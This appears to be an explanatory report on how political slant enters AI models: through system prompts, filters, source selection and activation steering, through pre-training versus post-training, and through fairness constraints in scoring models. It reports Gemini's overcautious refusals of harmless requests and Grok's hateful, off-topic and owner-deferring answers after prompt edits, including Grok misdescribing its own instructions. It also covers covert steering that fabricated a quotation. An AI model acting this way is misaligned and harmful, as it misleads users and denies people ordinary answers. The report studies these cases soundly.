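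Many chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input. The operator can favour some sources or exclude others. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that in February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump "spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change to the prompt. Grok's training had not changed, but its answers to questions about misinformation left out some of the evidence.

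Filters, like refusals, can create a slant if they block one side more often than the other, but they can't make a model argue for a different position.

Activation steering is the least visible method. It adds numbers to the model's internal state while the model writes.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Who can see it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions placed before the conversation | The probability of each token in the answer | The operator, and users if the company publishes it | Edit the text |
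| Prompt rewriting | Words added to or removed from the user's request | The request that the model receives | The operator; users see only the result | Switch off the rewriting program |
| Choice of sources | Search results | The facts and opinions available for the answer | Users, if the product shows its searches | Change the search rules |
| Filter | A request or a finished answer | Whether the user receives an answer, and in what form | Users may see a refusal but not the rule behind it | Change or remove the rule |
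| Activation steering | Numbers added to internal activations | The model's internal state at each token | Whoever runs the model | Set the added numbers to zero |

### Google's account of the Gemini images

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from making pictures of people about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google senior vice president gave two causes of the feature's failures. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players may not want them all of one ethnicity, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

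The Trump administration gives a different explanation in *Executive Order 14319*, which states that the model was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Raghavan and the administration agree that a deliberate adjustment for diversity produced false images. But Raghavan says the makers of a product meant for users all over the world forgot the exceptions, while the administration says they followed a rule that put diversity above accuracy. Raghavan has an obvious interest in calling the failure an oversight. The order offers no evidence of such a rule, and proving one would require internal guidelines or test results.

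The accounts may also differ on where the fault lay. The order's word "trained" implies that Google changed a model's parameters. Raghavan's word, "tuned", could mean that too, but it could also cover new instructions or rewritten requests, and he mentions neither training data nor rewriting in his post. NPR (2024) reported a "fine-tuning" error, which is more specific than Google's own explanation. The order is right about training if Google fine-tuned a model to vary the people it drew. It is wrong about training if the Gemini app instead added words to requests before sending them to Imagen 2, the separate image model on which Google built the feature. In that case, inspecting Imagen 2's training data would not have revealed the cause.

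Google's first remedy was to stop generating images of people altogether. This was fast, but it also took the feature away from users with ordinary requests.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

The Grok cases are easier to trace because xAI named the lines it blamed and later published many of its prompts. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. People who asked about HBO's name changes or a baseball player's salary got replies about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

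xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours. xAI promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

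SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok answered no. A chatbot's description of its instructions is weak evidence unless someone can compare it with the actual text.

#### The July instructions and their withdrawal

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated the published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full instruction required such claims to be well substantiated. Another line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

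xAI blamed different instructions. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, says that a code update late on 7 July had brought back some old lines by mistake. They were live for 16 hours. Staff ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

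None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user above its other values and to repeat hateful views already in a thread. The worst posts appeared within a day of the update, which supports this explanation. But the published line about politically incorrect claims was also new and could have contributed.

xAI suspended Grok's replies and removed the old code. According to *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, the company also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests a filter on the output. It then deleted the published line about politically incorrect claims but kept the one about the media, as eWeek reported. The deletion didn't last. On 15 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI restored an earlier prompt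 that allowed such claims.

#### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Its displayed reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments despite the one-word limit.

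Willison found no instruction to follow Musk in Grok's system prompt or in the instructions for its search tool, and guessed that the model had inferred whose opinion to look for from Musk's ownership of xAI. The company confirmed on 15 July that this was roughly correct. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* found that Grok cited Musk only on certain questions. The answers probably were not deliberate favouritism, although they looked like it, so the case is a warning against inferring intent from a model's answers.

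xAI's remedy was another instruction, telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second change, which Willison also recorded, dealt with a fault in the choice of sources. Users who asked Grok 4 for its surname had sometimes been told "MechaHitler", because the model searched the web and found jokes about the earlier scandal. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

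These published prompts let outsiders check part of the company's account, but the record was incomplete. Willison pointed out that the line about not being afraid to offend, which xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts, was not in the published history. Staff copied prompts to GitHub by hand. Automatic publication would be better evidence because it would include mistakes nobody knew about at the time.

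### How far the answers moved

The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder gives the example of a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With its May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk had promised to fix a Grok answer saying that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support.

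By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as also finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. So the instructions had large effects, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

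Testing old prompts through the same interface isolates their influence well, provided xAI didn't change the underlying model during the tests. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business version without the public version's political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Other tests have found a leftward slant in those chatbots, so "neutral" is relative, but the comparison supports the conclusion that xAI's instructions produced much of the difference.

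WBUR (2025) reports a simpler case, in which Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok later named low fertility rates instead, a concern of Musk's.

In 2026 xAI made Grok's politics a selling point. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes comparisons that Musk and other X users posted to promote Grok 4.20. Asked for a yes or no on whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini said the question was too nuanced. The questions were hand-picked and forced a choice, and the answers could have come from either training or instructions. The comparisons are also a poor guide to Grok's politics in general, because a later version, Grok 4.3, gave more one-sided answers on the left than on the right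 in the Washington Post's audit.

### Steering the model's internal state

In activation steering, researchers find a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers its components produce for each token) that tracks a concept, then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model generates text. Because this method uses no written instructions, publishing every prompt would not reveal it.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such a pattern for American politics in three small open models. They asked each model to write a statement in the name of each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations of every attention head, a component that draws on information from earlier tokens. One of the models, Llama 2 7B, has 1,024 heads.

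For each head, the researchers fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict the politician's position on a standard scale that is based on voting records and runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. On politicians left out of the fitting, the best heads' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. To check whether the models had merely memorised these public scores, the researchers had them write in the name of 400 news outlets and applied the same probes. The predictions correlated at between 0.72 and 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant.

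To steer a model, Kim and colleagues changed the activations of the most predictive heads at every token:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ (theta) is the direction the probe found, σ (sigma) is the usual spread of the activations, and α (alpha) is a number the operator chooses. A negative α makes the text more liberal, and a positive α makes it more conservative.

The researchers generated 1,134 essays on nine issues with α between −30 and 30. They used GPT-4o to rate the essays' slant after its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten people with varied politics. The highest correlations between α and slant were 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna, so steering worked on average but left a lot of variation between essays. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. Beyond ±30, the text became incoherent or thin. Without steering, all three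 models leaned liberal. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar technique also shifts political answers in several languages.

Steering can make a model less truthful as well as more partisan. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction learned from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer healthcare for everyone. When steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a Republican congressman, with a specific tax figure. Tam could find no source for the quotation, and steering in either direction produced similar ones.

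Tam calls the shifts predictable, but two of the five printed examples suggest otherwise. When steered right, the model argued against repealing Obamacare and defended the legality of enlarging the Supreme Court. Removing the partisan direction didn't guarantee neutrality either, since the model then completed the Medicare sentence with "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that some of the slant may lie along other directions or reappear in later layers.

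A developer, or anyone who runs an open-weight model, can steer the model this way and turn the steering on or off at will. The user sees only ordinary text. Kim and colleagues warn that a company could use the technique to give deliberately biased answers without any public discussion.

### Whether a prompt only brings out what training put there

A common objection is that these methods add no politics to a model, and that its politics really come from the training data. An instruction to be politically incorrect works only because the model has learned from its training text what such writing looks like, and steering relies on a pattern that training created. Musk has blamed the data too, writing in July 2025 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI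 apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

There is good evidence that training limits what a prompt can do. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting changed models' positions on some issues, but no technique tested changed their stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Grok-3-mini was the most resistant to prompting and Mistral-7B the least. The leftward movement in a third of Grok's answers also suggests that instructions are an imprecise way to adjust a model's answers.

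But training gives a model many possible answers to a political question, and the instructions help determine which one the user gets. Grok's training text no doubt included claims about white genocide in South Africa, yet people who asked about HBO did not hear about them until someone edited the prompt. Answers can also draw on search results, including articles written after training ended. The objection is right that a model's abilities come from training, but the operator still has some responsibility for how the model uses them.

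Records of training data therefore can't be used to detect this kind of adjustment. A complete list of Grok's training texts would have been the same before, during and after the 16 hours when the old instructions were live. Finding the cause required reading the instructions and testing Grok with individual lines removed. US agencies may ask vendors for their system prompts, but a copy supplied at the time of purchase could be out of date the next day. A dated log of every change to prompts, search rules, filters and steering would be more useful, as would regular tests of the product that people actually use.

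## Whether political slant comes from the training text or from later adjustment

An instruction can only bring out what a model has already learned in training, and researchers disagree about which stage of training produces a political slant. Ceron and colleagues found that models take the same side on policy questions as the text they learned from, even before post-training. Bladon and Bent found little preference between countries in most base models and much stronger preferences after post-training. Both results can be right, because they concern different kinds of slant. Together with other experiments, they suggest that a model picks up its political associations in pre-training and that post-training strongly affects how much those associations show in its answers.

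### The earlier view

Researchers long assumed that slanted text makes slanted models, and they had some experimental support. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pre-training of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from the news or Reddit, then gave them the Political Compass Test. The models' scores generally moved toward the slant of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller.

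This is good evidence that text can cause a slant, but not that it causes most of the slant in a modern chatbot, because the added text was concentrated and came at the end of training. Feng and colleagues also found that GPT models were more libertarian than the older BERT family. They suggested that the older models were trained more on books and the newer ones more on the web, which is more liberal. They added that human feedback might explain part of the difference, but they had no way to separate the two effects.

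### Comparing the text's stances with the model's

Pre-training collections are too large to read, so Ceron and colleagues drew random samples. They aimed for 500,000 documents from the main Olmo 3 collection and 200,000 from most others, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Their classifiers labeled more documents left-leaning than right-leaning in every collection. To check this without a classifier, they looked at the known politics of the news outlets in three collections and found a left-leaning imbalance there too.

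A count of left-leaning documents doesn't reveal what they argue for. The researchers therefore measured stances on eight policies, including a larger welfare state, stricter migration rules, and law and order. For the text, they used this formula:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

Sixty supporting documents and forty opposing ones would give a stance of 0.2. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They phrased each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always agreed with a policy would score 1, and one that agreed about as often as it disagreed would score near 0.

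The team then calculated the correlation between each model's eight scores and the eight scores for its training text, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average over seven comparisons was 0.88.

| Model | Text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Main pre-training collection | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, base | Mid-training collection | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning set | 0.96 |
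| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference set | 0.93 |
| Olmo 3, finished | Preference set | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 (not significant) |

The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished one, though less strongly, and it had no clear stance on two of the eight policies. This is the main evidence that the slant begins in pre-training.

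The correlations, however, don't show whether the model leans more strongly than the text. If the text scored 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three policies and the model scored 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, the correlation would be 1, even though the model's slant was four times as strong. Post-training could therefore turn a slight slant into a strong one without changing the correlation.

The stances in the four pre-training and mid-training collections also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause.

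*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with text about those cases in public training collections. Two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with their own pre-training collection at 0.57 and 0.63. The researchers found no significant correlation with post-training data, and most models did not match American public opinion. But GPT-4o also matched three of the collections, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. A model can match a collection simply because that collection resembles the web text it was trained on.

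### Country preferences before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with their finished versions. They wrote 79 scenarios about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crossed the border. They filled in the names of eight countries, which make 28 pairs, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They also swapped the order of the names to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

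They reported the results as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

Zero means that the model is equally likely to choose either country. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15, or about a 46% chance of choosing China, to +2.91, or about 95%. Its odds of favouring China rose about 21-fold. (The paper gives 18, which is the odds after post-training, not the change.)

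| Model | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 (Western developers) | −0.73 to −0.15 | lower in all three | −2.04 to −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China, and all three Western ones moved away. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125), so the pattern is weak evidence that models shift toward their developer's side. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total shift. GLM's base model is the one the researchers suspect had already been trained on instruction-style data. A move away from China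 doesn't necessarily reflect a bias toward the developer's own country. The French model, Mistral, scored −1.46 on France when the questions were in English, though +0.45 when they were in French.

The researchers based these scores on only 31 of the 79 scenarios. They kept those in which models usually reversed their answer when the question was reversed, because a model that names the same country as both more and less justified has no real preference. This filter is sensible, but it means the scores describe only the situations that models handled consistently. A looser filter that kept 75 scenarios gave shifts in the same directions.

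The base models' neutrality is also open to doubt. Six of the seven gave the two answer letters a combined probability of at least 99%, so they were following the format, but a model can do that even if its choice of letter depends little on what the question means. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, which makes its score almost meaningless. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes have made an existing preference measurable instead of creating one.

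Even the Qwen result depends on the method. When the researchers let Qwen write out its reasoning before choosing, it picked China and the other country about equally often, and its average log-odds at the moment of choosing fell to +0.84. Other checks, however, suggest that the preference is real. Qwen favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one called Bretherland. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score from +3.09 to +1.37 but didn't remove the preference.

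### One base model, two sets of examples

A cleaner test of post-training starts from the same base model and changes only the examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and two popular fine-tuning sets, WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

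On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them values. The difference must come from the fine-tuning, since the base model was the same. But models trained on Alpaca tended to be supportive on other topics too, so they may have learned to be agreeable rather than to take a political side.

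Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the models' stances very little. The preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style or length and took similar positions. Raters can't reward a political position that both answers take, which limits how far the formula that magnifies the majority view among raters applies in practice. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with opposite positions, direct preference optimization strongly reinforced a model's existing stance but moved the model only part of the way toward the opposite one.

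### Stereotypes that survive post-training

Some biases hardly change after pre-training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared the probabilities a model gave to pairs of sentences, such as one describing Italians as lazy and one describing them as diligent. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes developed within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills, and then stayed fairly steady. The preference was stronger when the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text.

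To test whether post-training had changed the mechanism behind the stereotypes, the researchers disrupted the part of the sentence that named the group and then restored the model's internal activations. Activations from the base model worked about as well in the finished model as the finished model's own activations, and vice versa. Post-training had apparently left the internal representation of the stereotypes in place.

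The study tested stereotypes about race, gender, religion and similar characteristics, not party politics. A model could plausibly learn to associate a party with corruption in the same way, but its preference for one sentence over another doesn't predict what a chatbot will say when someone asks for its view.

### Which parties' texts surprise a model

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, used another measure that works equally well before and after post-training. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

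perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and L is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The researchers tested five base models and their finished versions on manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For speeches in the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group, where lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict. The figures were 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. The model was therefore mostly better at predicting the large traditional groups, rather than simply the left, though one small Eurosceptic group scored 17.9. In manifestos in ten languages, social democrats were usually the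 easiest to predict and nationalists the hardest.

Post-training made all the speeches more surprising to the models but barely changed the order of the groups. Scores before and after correlated at 0.97 or higher. Models also tended to translate the more surprising groups' speeches less well. Correlations between perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.26 to −0.88, depending on the model and the quality measure, although with only eight groups the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

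Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether it agrees with it. A party's writing is easy to predict if it uses stock phrases, whatever the party stands for, and a model that predicts a nationalist manifesto poorly might still defend it on request.

### State media in the training text

The best causal evidence that political slant can come from pre-training text is from research on Chinese propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for passages matching news articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or an official study app had distributed. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the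 share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

The researchers then continued pre-training separate copies of Llama 2 13B, whose original training text included little Chinese, on scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general Chinese web pages. All versions then received standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

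This slant came from pre-training text and survived post-training, so the title of Bladon and Bent's paper, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, can't be true in general. However, the experiment's added text was far more concentrated than it would be in a commercial model's training data, and the post-training did not resemble what a Chinese company might do to meet its government's rules. The 80% figure measures how often answers were more favourable, not by how much.

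Commercial models behave as expected from the experiment. Research assistants rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answers as more favourable to China than its English answers 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language if the country had less press freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is only a correlation.

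Bladon and Bent may have found the same effect. All seven of their base models moved toward China when the questions were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If each model were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, all seven would move in the same direction less than 2% of the time. But the Chinese questions imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which could have produced the shift without any difference in content.

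### Why the findings differ

The studies measure different things. People argue about welfare and migration all over the web, so a base model can absorb many opinions on them. They rarely discuss which of two countries was in the right in an invented border incident, so post-training can influence the answer more. Results also vary by topic among finished models. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested models with 36,000 writing requests and found that the language of the request mattered most on China-related issues, while the developer's country better predicted differences on US governance and foreign policy. Comparing countries of origin can't show which stage of training caused a slant because, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a developer's region affects its training data, its choice of languages and its moderation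 rules.

The way researchers measure slant also affects which stage seems to matter. Base models are poor at answering questions, so a score near zero may reflect either political balance or an inability to answer. Ceron and colleagues treat a weak lean in a base model as an early form of the final model's lean, while Bladon and Bent treat a score near zero as neutral. Studies that measure the probability a model assigns to existing sentences avoid this problem, and they find that post-training changes little. But post-training mainly teaches a model how to respond to people, which those studies don't measure.

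In Olmo 3, moreover, pre-training and fine-tuning push the model in the same direction. The main pre-training collection is about 4 terabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the 3-gigabyte fine-tuning set. But the fine-tuning set is more one-sided, comes later and consists of answers for the model to imitate. Its stance is also significantly stronger than that of the earlier text on five of the eight policies. If both sets lean left, either would produce a left-leaning model. The base model is also not purely a product of web text, because its developers included instruction data in mid-training.

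The most likely explanation for slant on left–right policy is that pre-training sets its direction and post-training affects its strength. Post-training was probably the main cause of Qwen's preference for China. None of these studies can show what share of a commercial chatbot's slant comes from each stage.

### An experiment that could settle it

To measure those shares, researchers would have to vary both stages in the same experiment. They would pre-train several copies of a model on text with different political balances, then give each copy several different post-training sets. Everything else would stay fixed, including the model's size, the amount of text, the non-political documents, and the topics and quality of the political ones. They would also need to repeat each run with different random starting values. Yahia and colleagues found that scores for one type of stereotype, about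 physical appearance, varied by 19 percentage points between models that differed only in those values.

At least one post-training set should contain nothing political, so that it teaches the base model to answer questions without teaching it what to say about politics. The researchers could then question the model properly. They would need several such sets on different subjects, since Graham and colleagues found that even examples about music can shift a model's political slant.

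Suppose the results looked like this, with 0 for a balanced model and 1 for one that always takes the left's side (the numbers are invented):

| Pre-training text | Non-political post-training | Left-leaning post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Left-leaning | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Slanted pre-training alone adds 0.1 and slanted post-training alone adds 0.3, but together they add 0.6. The extra 0.2 appears only when both stages are slanted. If real models behave like this, part of their slant can't be attributed to either the training text or the later adjustment alone.

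Parts of the experiment have already been done. Bhatia and colleagues varied post-training from a fixed base model, and Waight and colleagues varied pre-training text before similar post-training. Yahia and colleagues used 25 small models that differ only in their pre-training text, and training each of them on the same few post-training sets would take fairly little compute. Bladon and Bent propose testing saved checkpoints from each stage of an open model's training. That would show when a slant appears, but the text and the training method change together between stages, so it would be harder to tell which caused it.

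### What an inherited slant means for the charge of intent

If a slant comes from pre-training text, there is much less reason to think a developer put it there on purpose. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training collections didn't overlap, and all the collections leaned left. That suggests a common cause, such as the make-up of the English-language web, more than a decision by any one company. A developer could still choose sources for political reasons, but the slant alone would not be evidence of that.

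A slant from post-training doesn't prove intent either. Bladon and Bent note that training a model to be helpful or harmless could change the views it expresses about countries as a side effect. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that a DeepSeek model was more biased about Taiwan's sovereignty in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what its training text would lead one to expect. The study suggests that the company may have tuned the model to influence foreigners, but calls this speculative. The purpose is known when Chinese regulations require a restriction, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* separates such restrictions from biases that models inherit.

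Someone other than the developer can also deliberately introduce a slant into the training text. Chinese officials, for example, scripted news articles to influence readers. A company that collects copies of those articles from the web may pass on that influence without knowing that its training text includes them.

### Is it neutral to leave the slant alone?

Leaving an inherited slant in place favours whoever publishes the most text that developers can easily collect. Waight and colleagues point out that state media often make their articles free, while many producers of high-quality content are making theirs harder to access. The slant can also affect tools that never discuss politics. Feng and colleagues built hate speech and misinformation detectors from their left-leaning and right-leaning models. The detectors were about equally accurate overall, but they treated posts differently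 depending on the identity group discussed, and claims differently depending on the partisan source.

Leaving a slant in place has political effects. A developer can fix bad translations of a small party's speeches without taking a side, but correcting a slant on welfare requires deciding what a balanced model would say. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the text they used, not to use equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. Even if a developer didn't introduce a slant on purpose, it is no longer accidental once they find it and don't disclose it.

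Even if a model's slant comes from its training text, developers don't necessarily have to correct it there. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to begin in pre-training, but their own results show that the effects of changing the training text can be unpredictable. Leaving Reddit out of one collection made the model's gender scores more even, but its race scores moved in opposite directions on two benchmarks. Political Consistency Training made a finished model much more even-handed with about a thousand prompts, regardless of where its slant came from.

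## Fairness constraints in models that score people

A model that scores people for bail or credit doesn't produce text about politics, so nobody can test it for slant by asking for two opposing speeches. A contested view of society can still enter it, most directly through a fairness constraint on its scores or errors. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group's records than in another's, no useful model can meet all the constraints that sound obviously fair. Someone has to choose between them, and the choice depends partly on why the records differ.

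### How a constraint changes a model

Suppose a court wants a model to predict which defendants will face a new charge within two years. Its records cover 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people faced a new charge, and in group B, 200 did, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The model's developer can impose a fairness constraint by adjusting the data before training, or can impose one during or after training.

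Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training. A common formula is:

weight = (group's share of all records × outcome's share of all records) / share of records with that group and that outcome

Half the records come from group A, 35% of all records have a new charge, and 25% are from group A and have a new charge. Each person in A with a new charge therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.7, while each person in B with a new charge gets 1.75. The weights for people without a new charge are 1.3 in A and about 0.81 in B. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 35%, so group and outcome are unrelated in the data the model learns from.

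A penalty leaves the records alone and changes what the training program tries to minimise:

total cost = prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)²

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The simplest possible model uses only a person's group. If its prediction error is the sum of the two groups' average squared errors, the best scores with λ = 0 are the base rates, 50% and 20%. They become 40% and 30% with λ = 1, and about 36% and 34% with λ = 10. A real model uses more facts about each person, but the penalty brings the groups' average scores closer together in the same way. Developers can instead penalise a gap in error rates.

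After training, the court can move the threshold for treating someone as high risk, either for everybody or separately for each group. Separate thresholds can equalise almost any single rate, but the court would then openly treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In 1991, Congress banned US employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

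### What the common measures require

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives exact definitions of the measures that feature most in disputes about criminal justice.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of people the model flags |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate (the share flagged among people without the outcome) and the false negative rate (the share missed among people with it) |
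| Calibration | The chance of the outcome among people with the same score |
| Predictive parity | The share of flagged people who have the outcome |

Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or college admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, even though the two criteria look almost identical. If most flagged people in one group are just above the threshold and most in the other are far above it, the second group's flags will be right more often, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

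### Why the measures conflict

Four quantities describe how a model performs on one group: the base rate (p), the share of flagged people who have the outcome (PPV, for positive predictive value), the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Any three of them fix the fourth. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the people with the outcome, so its correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

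FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now suppose that in both groups 80% of flags are right and the model misses 20% of the people with the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
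| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

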